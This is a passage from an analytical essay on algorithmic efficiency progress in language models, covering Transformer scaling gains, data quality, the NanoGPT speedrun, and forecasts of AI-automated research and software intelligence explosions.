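The two scale-dependent changes thus account for 88% of the total. The same inventions help far less in small training runs. At 10^16 operations, they give only about 20x over the whole period, less than the 32x from a decade of Moore's law. That is 1.3x a year, compared with 2.1x a year at the 2023 scale.

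### How one jump can look like a smooth trend

Suppose a new design's gain over the old one is proportional to C^b, where C is training compute. If compute grows by a factor of g each year, the gain grows by a factor of g^b, even if nobody invents anything after the new design. Gundlach and colleagues use compute growth of 4.1x a year and find that the gain of modern Transformers over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year. These figures imply:

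b = ln(1.63) / ln(4.1) ≈ 0.35

The fitted slopes give a similar answer. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093 / 0.067), or C^1.39, so b should be about 0.39. With the older Transformer's exponent, b would be 0.33.

For example, imagine a field that adopts the Transformer in year 0, when it is worth 77x, and then only increases compute:

| Year | Compute | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over the year-0 Transformer |
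| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1x | 77x | 1x |
| 2 | 17x | 205x | 1x |
| 4 | 283x | 544x | 1x |
| 6 | 4,750x | 1,440x | 1x |

On a logarithmic chart, the gain over an LSTM rises in a straight line by 0.21 orders of magnitude a year, a factor of about 1.6. A researcher who saw only that line might think the field was making a new discovery every year. Averaging over many components also makes progress look smooth, but it can't explain this line, which comes from a single jump.

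The last column shows no progress because both models use the same method, and extra compute helps them equally. Adding mixture of experts to the newer models would change little, because Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a constant 2x gain over a dense Transformer, which uses its whole network for every piece of text. A series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models therefore gains 63% a year relative to LSTMs and 0% a year relative to dense Transformers. Both figures are correct, but only the first suggests that methods are still improving.

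This matters for *Algorithmic progress in language models*, because in its fitted statistical model, methods improve only with the date. If the value of the Transformer grows as developers spend more compute, that growth can appear in the fit as improvement over time. In principle, comparing early and late models that used the same compute would reveal the mistake. But later models mostly used much more compute than earlier ones, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

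### How far to trust the extrapolation

Epoch AI's review calls the extrapolation "heroic" in spirit. The LSTM runs it describes used less than 10^17 operations, while the conclusions concern runs at least 100,000 times as large. This kind of inference can mislead. Later researchers found that Kaplan and colleagues had misjudged how to scale language models in their 2020 recipe, partly because they worked with models that were too small.

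The total is very sensitive to the LSTM's slope. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents, 0.026, by 25% in each direction. If they keep the LSTM's measured error at 10^16 operations fixed, the total ranges from 485x to 35,860x. If they keep the coefficient A fixed instead, it ranges from 17x to 2.16 million. The statistical error in the exponents is much smaller than these changes, at most 0.001. A greater concern is that few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might give them a steeper slope.

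The finding that a few changes produced most of the progress is more robust than the estimate of total progress. If the total were only 485x and the other changes still contributed 2.6x, the two scale-dependent changes would account for about 85% of the progress on a logarithmic scale.

The total of 3,360x also leaves a factor of 6.5 in the original 22,000x unexplained. Better datasets and text splitting could explain most of that gap, since the published estimates for them multiply to about 5x. But the 22,000x is an extrapolation, so coming within a factor of 6.5 of it is weak confirmation. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, calls the agreement puzzling because the paper omits innovations that should explain some of the gain, such as methods for handling long texts.

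Figures from different versions of the paper are easy to mix up. Epoch AI uses an earlier version, which gave an efficiency gain of 2.23x a year instead of 2.1x. Over 11 years, that difference doubles the total gain from about 3,400x to 6,800x. Epoch AI also gives a gain of over 20,000x, but only for training runs of 10^23 operations.

The estimated rate of progress depends as much on the dates chosen as on the scale. In a follow-up post, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach interpolates the paper's results to 10^18 operations and gets a gain of 1.58x a year from 2012 to 2023. For 2019 to 2023 alone, the experiments predict a total gain of only 2.85x, or 1.3x a year, because the Transformer came earlier. This record contains only one very large change, so it can't show how often such changes occur.

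### Better data as a rival explanation

Estimates of very fast progress are hard to believe because model designs have not changed much. Epoch AI points out in a review that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a gain of 10x a year would make the later model's methods about a million times as efficient, yet the two models' algorithms are not very different. Innovations whose benefits depend on scale could explain part of this mismatch. The review's other explanation is that developers have much better training data.

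According to the review, Beren Millidge made the best version of this argument in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Developers used to train on largely unfiltered web pages. They now filter text heavily, choose the mixture of sources carefully and use models to write additional text aimed at the skills they want. Companies that supply training data earn large sums (Surge AI, for example, had revenue of over $1 billion), which suggests that developers find the data valuable.

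A process like this could bring many small gains, because developers can improve each source and each filter separately. It would also explain why, as Epoch AI notes, models improved in the year before its review without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent innovations can't easily explain that. But some researchers tried to exclude models trained on other models' outputs and still found very fast progress, so the review's author is not convinced that data explains all of it.

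#### A direct comparison

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared the progress that came from model recipes with the progress that came from training data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked a published model recipe and a public collection of training text. They trained models with combinations of these recipes and collections, using up to 10^19 operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests.

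At 10^19 operations, the best data improved efficiency by 12.0x over the 2019 data (1.51x a year), and the 2025 recipe improved it by 3.7x over the 2019 recipe (1.24x a year). On a logarithmic scale, data accounted for about two-thirds of the separately measured gains.

The gains overlap here too. Changing both data and recipe improved efficiency by 1.57x a year, or about 15x in total, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12.0x and 3.7x would give 44x. Patel and Han describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent because adding a data effect and a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in test scores. But the effects on test scores can add in this way even if the compute savings don't multiply.

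The experiment includes only one collection per year, so it doesn't show that data improved in many small steps. The results also didn't improve steadily, since a collection called the Pile did much worse than the older OpenWebText. This is probably because the Pile includes a lot of specialized material, such as patents and computer code, that helps little on these tests.

Patel and Han also warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have more capacity to learn from low-quality text. Filtering too hard can even hurt them, because so little text is left that they have to repeat it many times. The experiment may also understate recipe changes whose main purpose is to keep very large training runs stable. Both problems would make data look more important at small scale than it is for the largest models.

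#### Data or the way developers use it

Gundlach doubts that data quality explains most of the gain. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, he compares the original GPT-2 Small with a replication by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, which matched it on one test using about a tenth as much training text, counting repetitions. But the original was probably trained on the same text many times, while Karpathy's version was trained on each piece once. Gundlach guesses that better text accounts for only 2x to 4x of the gain and that the rest came from using the text more efficiently.

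The disagreement comes partly from how progress is measured. Gundlach's experiments and *Algorithmic progress in language models* measure how well a model predicts text. Training on textbooks may do little to help a model predict ordinary web pages, but it can help a lot on a science exam. Better data could therefore explain much of the progress on benchmarks but little of the 22,000x gain.

Comparisons of cost have the same ambiguity. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that matching GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 seven years later, about 600 times less. Its author, who says he is not an expert, would be shocked if better data had not played a major role. Gundlach estimates that hardware also became roughly ten times cheaper per operation. That leaves a factor of about 60, or 1.8 a year, for better data, methods and programming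 combined.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The most detailed record of small improvements is *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024), which lists the results of a competition called the NanoGPT speedrun. Contributors try to train a language model about the size of GPT-2 Small to a fixed prediction error as quickly as possible on eight H100 processors. They may change the method but not the training text, so the improvements can't come from better data.

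The list of records is reliable enough to compare the sizes of the steps. Most entries have a log, and contributors who change the training method must show statistically that their runs reach the target. The organizers changed the timing rules after record 21 and re-timed it so that later results could be compared with it. Records 22 to 25 probably missed the target error slightly, at 3.281 instead of 3.28, but together they improved the time by only 4%.

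Training time fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 2.345 minutes in October 2025 through 40 improvements. The largest made training 1.47 times faster and combined four separate changes. The five largest accounted for 54% of the progress on a logarithmic scale, so gains were uneven, but no single change dominated as the Transformer does in Gundlach's reconstruction.

METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems, followed the competition until March 2026, when the time had fallen to 1.43 minutes. The table combines the two sources.

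| Period | Improvements | Total gain | Average gain per improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 20 | 15.3x | 15% |
| January to October 2025 | 20 | 1.29x | 1.3% |
| October 2025 to March 2026 | 36 | 1.64x | 1.4% |

From the first period to the second, improvements came about as often but were much smaller, so progress slowed smoothly. The five months after October 2025 then brought more progress than the previous nine, because improvements came more often and stopped shrinking. A forecaster in October might have concluded from the slowdown that little was left to gain.

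The early gains were large mainly because the starting program was behind the state of the art. METR used an AI model to help classify each record, and found that most of the first 20 imported or adapted known methods. Only one of those 20, the Muon optimizer, was an invention. A third of the later records were inventions. Over the whole period, imported ideas contributed a 6.7x gain, adapted ones 3.0x and invented ones 1.6x.

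METR also judged how original each idea was. Shallow and moderate changes, such as adjusting settings or switching to a better software library, together produced about 21x of the 31x speedup, or 89% of the progress on a logarithmic scale.

Small improvements can still reach users as one large jump. The competition has a second track for a model almost three times as large. In January 2025, Jordan scaled up the methods from the small track and cut the larger model's training time from 5.8 hours to 29.3 minutes. The second track therefore begins with a single 12x step, although the small track had arrived at the same methods over about 20 separate records. A tenfold improvement in one release of the optimization program CPLEX came about in a similar way.

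#### What the speedrun leaves out

The speedrun competition began seven years after the Transformer appeared, so it mostly shows refinement within one design. It also favors changes that help at one small scale. The October 2024 method made training 2.5x cheaper for a model 12 times as large, compared with about 3.5x faster for the small model, though the two comparisons used different tests. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach finds no speedrun improvement that clearly becomes more valuable with scale.

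Gundlach thinks the modest size of most records supports his view that a few great algorithms drive efficiency. He estimates that methods for training models like GPT-2 improved by only about 1.6x a year between 2019 and 2026. If overall progress was much faster, the rest must have come from something the competition doesn't capture. That could be scale-dependent innovations, as he believes, but it could also be better data.

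The list of records also leaves out failed attempts, which can take up much of the work behind a steady series of small gains. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, METR estimated that each 1% speedup took about 16 hours of human work. Contributors told METR that most of this time went into ideas that didn't work.

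### Reasoning models

The move to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, may have been another large jump. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg (2025) that this change was equivalent to using about 10x more compute in the main training run. Developers train these models mostly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and gets rewards for good answers.

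A 10x gain is larger than the gain from rebalancing model size and text, but much smaller than the estimated gain from the Transformer at the 2023 scale. Ordinary progress, at 2.1x a year, would take about three years to match it. But it shouldn't be added to the other gains, because it reflects performance on benchmarks rather than prediction error. Reasoning models also cost much more to run because they generate far more text for each answer.

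It is also unclear whether to count this as one change. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge argues that reinforcement learning started to work partly because better data had made models good enough to earn some rewards from the start. Years of small improvements may therefore have made a sudden one possible. Patel and Han say that many of the gains of the past two years have come from reinforcement learning, which neither their experiment nor Gundlach's covers.

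## What does each pattern imply for extrapolating machine learning efficiency?

Gradual slowing would change a five-year forecast of machine learning efficiency only modestly, but step-like progress would make the forecast far more uncertain. If efficiency starts out improving at an illustrative 3x a year, a constant trend gives 243x in five years, and the gradually slowing paths calculated below give 137x and 208x. If progress instead comes in random 100x jumps with the same average rate, there is a 30% chance of no gain and a one-in-three chance of at least 10,000x. The pattern matters more in forecasts where AI systems take over AI research, because each improvement then affects how soon the next one comes.

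### Is machine learning like a mature algorithm?

Sorting has an exact definition, and mathematicians have proved how few comparisons it needs. Nobody has defined "train a capable model" that precisely or knows the least compute it could take. Sorting's goal is also fixed, while developers can change what they train models to do when progress on an old goal slows.

This difference is smaller than it looks. A forecaster can make the machine learning problem exact by fixing a test and a target score, as the NanoGPT speedrun does. Researchers working on textbook problems also changed the question, for example by accepting approximate answers. And a limit can exist before anyone proves it, as it did for sequence alignment. Without a known optimum, it is harder to foresee when progress will end, but it could still end gradually or in steps.

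Machine learning systems also have many parts, which should make their progress smoother than that of a single algorithm. But optimization solvers have many parts too, and one CPLEX release still brought a tenfold speedup.

Research effort has grown faster in machine learning than it is known to have grown on any textbook problem. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that staff at the leading AI companies grew by 2x to 3x a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the world's AI computing capacity grows by about 3.3x a year. In the record process, this kind of growth keeps the waits between improvements from lengthening. But it can't last, because at 2.5x a year, a company with 1,000 researchers would need 9.5 million ten years later. Once growth slows, the waits should lengthen unless AI systems do more of the research.

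The best argument for the comparison is that machine learning may also depend on a few large ideas. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the reconstructed gain to two changes. But we can't tell from one change as large as the Transformer how often such changes occur.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses algorithms in general only as an outside check. On very large problems, close to half of the algorithm families hardly improved, about a quarter doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter doubled in less than a year. Eth and Davidson give more weight to language models, where they estimate that efficiency doubles about every six months. They are right to, because averages over decades can hide long plateaus.

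Solvers resemble machine learning more closely than textbook algorithms do, because they too have many parts and are tested on many problems. Their record suggests fairly steady progress with an occasional large jump.

### Five years from 3x a year

A gain of 3x a year is 0.477 factors of ten a year. To project it along a logistic curve, a forecaster has to decide how much headroom is left and where on the curve the field is now. The calculations here assume that progress is at its fastest today, which puts the field at the curve's midpoint. The ceiling L is then twice the headroom. The steepest slope of a logistic curve is kL/4, so k = 4 × 0.477 / L, and the gain after t years, in factors of ten, is:

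gain = L / (1 + exp(-kt)) – L/2

Four factors of ten of headroom give L = 8 and k = 0.239, and eight give L = 16 and k = 0.119.

In the stepped case, each jump multiplies efficiency by 100, or two factors of ten. Jumps must arrive every 4.2 years on average to match the average gain of 0.477 factors of ten a year. If jumps arrive at random at that rate, the expected number in five years is 1.19. The Poisson distribution gives a 30% chance of no jump, 36% of one, 22% of two and 12% of three or more.

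| Path | Gain after 5 years | Gain after 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant 3x a year | 243x | 59,000x |
| Logistic, eight factors of ten left | 208x | 19,000x |
| Logistic, four factors of ten left | 137x | 2,100x |
| Random 100x jumps | Median 100x, 30% chance of none | Median 10,000x, 9% chance of none |

Over five years, the starting rate matters more than whether the curve is exponential or logistic. Even with only a factor of 10,000 of improvement left, the logistic total is within a factor of two of the exponential one. Raising the rate from 3x to 4x a year would increase the exponential total from 243x to 1,024x. Epoch AI's range of 2x to 50x a year would compound to between 32x and about 300 million x. By year ten, the curve matters much more, and the logistic path with the least headroom is a factor of 28 below the exponential.

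The slowdown would also be hard to see at first. With four factors of ten left, the annual gain falls from 3x to 2.8x after two years and to 2.2x after five. But a ceiling can raise the forecast too. If better methods had gained four factors of ten so far and eight remained, the field would not yet have reached the midpoint, so progress would speed up before it slowed. The five-year gain would then be about 400x.

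Steps change the central forecast modestly but greatly widen the error range. Even when the forecaster knows the average rate and the size of the jumps exactly, the middle 80% of outcomes runs from 1x to 1,000,000x. Smaller jumps narrow the range. If each jump is a 10x gain and jumps come every 2.1 years on average, the median is still 100x, but the chance of no gain falls to 9%.

The calculation so far assumes that these jumps keep coming at a constant average rate, so it leaves out the possibility that they stop. If there is also a one-in-three chance that the most recent 100x jump was the last, the chance of no gain in five years rises to 54%, so the median forecast becomes no gain.

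### Why the returns to research effort matter

Forecasts in which AI improves AI software depend on the returns to research effort (r), which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), published by the research organization Forethought, presents the most detailed of these models. It holds compute fixed and simulates what happens after AI fully automates AI research.

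A simplified version shows why 1 is the threshold. Let S be software efficiency and I the cumulative research input, so that S = I^r in suitable units. Once AI systems do the research, better software provides more research labor, so input builds up at a rate proportional to S:

dI/dt = I^r

growth rate of I = I^(r – 1)

If r is above 1, this growth rate rises as research accumulates. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls, and each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the one before, even though the AI systems keep improving.

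Davidson and Houlden also allow for researchers who work in parallel and duplicate each other's efforts:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r – 1))

The number p is how many times the pace of progress doubles if the amount of parallel labor suddenly doubles. Their median guess for p is 0.3. At that value, each doubling of efficiency takes 10% less time than the last if r = 2, and 23% more if r = 0.5. At their median estimate of r = 1.2, each doubling takes only 3% less time, so progress accelerates slowly.

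#### How the shape of progress changes r

If cumulative research input doubles every year, r is the number of times efficiency doubles in a year, which is 1.58 at a rate of 3x per year. On the logistic path with four factors of ten left to gain, r falls steadily to 1.13 after five years and drops below 1 after about six. With eight factors of ten left, it drops below 1 after about twelve years.

In the stepped case, the estimate depends on which years the researcher measures. A 100x jump is 6.6 doublings, so a three-year window with one jump gives r = 2.2. About half of all three-year windows contain no jump and give r = 0. The long-run value is 1.58 in both cases. An estimate from a ten-year window would still typically be off by about 65%.

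Existing estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Davidson and Houlden cite Epoch AI estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition and 1.6 for SAT solvers. The chess estimate could depend heavily on which years are included, given how much chess programs improved in 2008 alone.

Davidson and Houlden start from the r of 1.4 for image recognition. They double it because more efficient training also makes more capable models possible, and raise it to 4 to include post-training. They then reduce it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because some past gains relied on ever-larger hardware. They subtract another 0.5 for the progress they expect by 2030, which gives 1.2. This subtraction assumes that r falls by a constant amount with each tenfold gain, so the estimate already includes gradual slowing. If r stayed level until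 close to the ceiling, their figure would be 1.7.

Estimates put r between 0.4 and 3.6, and they could be too low or too high. Epoch AI points out that earlier estimates used a rate of progress of about 3x a year. Replacing it with Epoch AI's guess of 10x would roughly double r. But r would be too high if some of the gains that existing models attribute to research effort came from larger training runs.

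After automation, r is assumed to keep falling by a constant amount with each doubling of software, reaching zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings left before the ceiling. Davidson and Houlden say this assumption could easily be very wrong in either direction, because returns might worsen much sooner or hold up until software is within a factor of ten of the ceiling. If algorithms improve in steps, progress could also stall well below the ceiling because nobody has found the next idea.

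Their simulations give about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten. They modeled neither a radical new paradigm nor an early end to gains from the current one, which they say understates the chance of extreme outcomes in both directions.

### How much room is left?

Davidson and Houlden estimate that software could improve by another 6 to 16 factors of ten after AI systems fully automate AI research. They have no lower bound to work from, so they start with the human brain. If the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second for 30 years, a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 operations. They assume that developers will use about 10^28 operations to train the first system that fully automates AI research. If that system does as much useful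 work per operation as a brain, its training is 4 factors of ten less efficient than human learning. They widen this estimate to 2 to 6 factors of ten.

They then guess how far human learning is from the limit:

| Possible improvement on human learning | Guessed gain |
| --- | --- |
| Learning from far more data | 10x to 100,000x |
| Spending more time on relevant material | 3x to 10x |
| Better learning material | 3x to 300x |
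| Avoiding the brain's physical constraints | 3x to 100x |
| Building on the differences between people | 3x to 10x |
| A better learning algorithm | 3x to 30x |
| Better coordination between copies | 3x to 10x |

Multiplying these guesses gives between 4 and 14 factors of ten. Davidson and Houlden cut the upper figure to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and some of the gains may overlap. Adding the 2 to 6 factors of ten between the AI system and the brain gives the total of 6 to 16.

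The largest item in the table shows how uncertain the method is. The brain has about 10^14 synapses but takes in only about 10^9 data points in 30 years, if each second counts as one. The "Chinchilla" rule for language models calls for about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. By that rule, brains would be severely undertrained, but nobody knows whether it applies to them.

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, an earlier Forethought note by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), estimated the headroom at about 13 factors of ten, with a range of 9 to 17. It used the same comparison with the brain but assumed 10^29 operations for training. Each extra factor of ten in the assumed training compute adds a factor of ten to the headroom, so the estimate depends partly on how inefficient future training turns out to be.

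The range also describes a different gain from the one most efficiency studies measure. Davidson and Houlden estimate how much more capable a system could become with the same training compute. They think the possible reduction in compute at the same capability could be much smaller, because training a highly capable system must take some minimum amount. A forecaster therefore can't simply use 6 to 16 as the headroom for a compute-equivalent gain measured at a fixed level of performance.

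Even as a rough guide, the range doesn't show how quickly anyone could use the headroom. For maximum flow with arbitrary capacities, the best bound for the example network has been about seven factors of ten above the proven limit since 1988. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the gains they allow for would be far larger than any in the historical record. They also mention that Erdil and Barnett doubt a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one factor of ten.

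At 3x a year, a millionfold improvement would take more than 12 years, so this headroom need not limit a five-year forecast, but automation could change that. Davidson and Houlden's median guess is that it would initially make software progress eight times as fast, which would fit five years of ordinary progress into less than eight months.

### Would automated researchers shorten the waits?

If large improvements come from trying many ideas, more researchers should find them sooner. Davidson and Houlden imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labor by 900. They expect progress to become only 2 to 32 times as fast, because researchers working in parallel hinder one another and share a fixed amount of compute for experiments.

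If 100x jumps came eight times as often, the average wait for one would fall from 4.2 years to about six months, and the chance of a year without one would fall from 79% to 15%. Automation could therefore shorten the plateaus. But if the pool of ideas is fixed, the record process implies that the waits would lengthen again as attempts accumulated.

But AI systems may mainly add attempts at easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimizes an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. Cunningham and colleagues explain that in this model, agents soon exhaust the easy improvements and gain little from searching further. A METR experiment on the NanoGPT speedrun fits this account. The Decoder reports that six AI models started from an already highly optimized program and could each spend up to $10,000. According to Cunningham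 and colleagues, agents found improvements cheaply at first, but performance roughly leveled off once spending reached the low thousands of dollars per run. The curve they show comes from a single run, so the exact point is uncertain. If this pattern is general, current agents will bring small gains sooner but do little to shorten the waits for large ones.

#### Ideas that need large training runs

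Even very capable automated researchers might need more compute. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Other innovations work only at large scale. For example, training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time. Researchers who ran a million small experiments could therefore miss an innovation that works only in large models, or choose one that fails in them.

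Compute may also limit how useful an idea is once someone has found it. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula, in which A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute:

capability = min(A, T) × T

If A is 1,000 and T is 10, capability is 10 × 10 = 100. Doubling T raises capability to 400, but with compute, T, fixed at 10, no improvement in algorithms can raise it above 100. Automated researchers could then make many discoveries with no effect until someone built larger computers.

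The main reply is that researchers may have found scale-dependent ideas because compute kept growing, so they had little reason to look for methods that make ever better use of small training runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that if compute stopped growing, human or automated researchers might look for such methods, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Eth and Davidson add that more efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same computers can run more experiments. Better training data could also bring gains without larger runs, although some of those gains may depend on scale too.

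Epoch AI's review argues that large gains at fixed compute are probably hard to find, since otherwise people would already have found them. The reply about incentives weakens this argument, because past researchers could always expect more compute. The review still predicts strong bottlenecks, and it describes a software intelligence explosion as less likely than its author thought before studying the question, but still possible.

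### Is the feedback already self-sustaining?

Probably not, according to a rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI systems can keep speeding up progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labor or training compute. In their model, this requires:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

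The return to research plays the same role as r. They estimate it by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Assuming both triple each year, the return is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, and find that an increase of 1 in ln(compute) adds about 6.5 points. With a return of 1, the feedback is self-sustaining if each extra point raises research effort by more than 1 / 6.5, or about 15%.

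To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic engineers reported that Claude made them 4x as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model available when Anthropic launched its coding agent in 2025. If the agent brought no gain at launch, a 4x gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. They think the 4x is very likely an overestimate, and a gain on engineering tasks usually raises total research output by less. But 9% is an average over the period, and they think the effect has been increasing.

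The conclusion is sensitive to the assumed rate of progress. If efficiency improves by 10x a year and research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, below the 9% estimate. But research effort may also be growing faster than 3x a year, which would lower the return and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In a research note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

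Dividing the two growth rates gives the return to research only when efficiency improves at a steady rate. Cunningham and colleagues consider this reasonable because they regard past progress as smooth. But the best-known trend estimates assume a constant rate, so they can't confirm that progress was smooth. If progress comes in jumps, a recent jump could make the feedback look self-sustaining, and a plateau could hide feedback that is strong over the long run.

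Automation could also produce steps. Suppose training involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI systems can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's compute by a factor of 100 reduces the total from 1 to 0.505, a gain of just under 2x, and improving it further would add almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. Efficiency would then plateau unless AI systems learned to improve the other process too.

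### What to watch for

The table shows what to expect from each pattern if research effort keeps growing at a constant percentage rate:

| Observation | Constant trend | Gradual slowing | Step-like exhaustion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gain per innovation, tested at the same scale | Stays the same | Shrinks | Stays large |
| Wait between large innovations | Stays the same | Large ones disappear as gains shrink | Lengthens |
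| Three years with no gain | Very unlikely | Very unlikely until near the ceiling | Fairly common |
| Estimates of r | Steady | Fall steadily | Swing between zero and high values |

A three-year plateau would be the most informative of these observations. Efficiency would rise 24x in the first three years on the logistic path with four factors of ten left, and 27x on a constant trend. If progress instead came in random 100x jumps, averaging one every 4.2 years, there would be a 49% chance of no gain in that time. To interpret a plateau, however, a forecaster would need to know whether research effort had kept growing. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish what they spend on researchers, experiments and AI systems that do research, which would help forecasters distinguish a shortage of ideas from a shortage of funding.

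Experiments at fixed compute would test whether new methods are still appearing or developers are mostly getting more from old ones. If each year's best methods kept bringing large gains in training runs of the same size, scaling up old ideas couldn't explain the progress. If gains over an old design such as the LSTM slowed as soon as compute stopped growing, compute would look like a much more serious bottleneck. The NanoGPT speedrun is a small version of this test, and The Decoder reports that it had reached a 33x speedup after 82 improvements. The same test on much larger models would also capture innovations whose benefits depend on scale.

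Fast progress alone wouldn't show that AI systems were driving it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares how strongly AI progress feeds back into AI research with how quickly further progress becomes harder. In its basic model, more productive research speeds up progress without making it self-amplifying, and self-amplification can begin before acceleration is visible. It would be better evidence if each generation of AI systems shortened the time needed for the next improvement of the same size while staff and compute stayed fixed.
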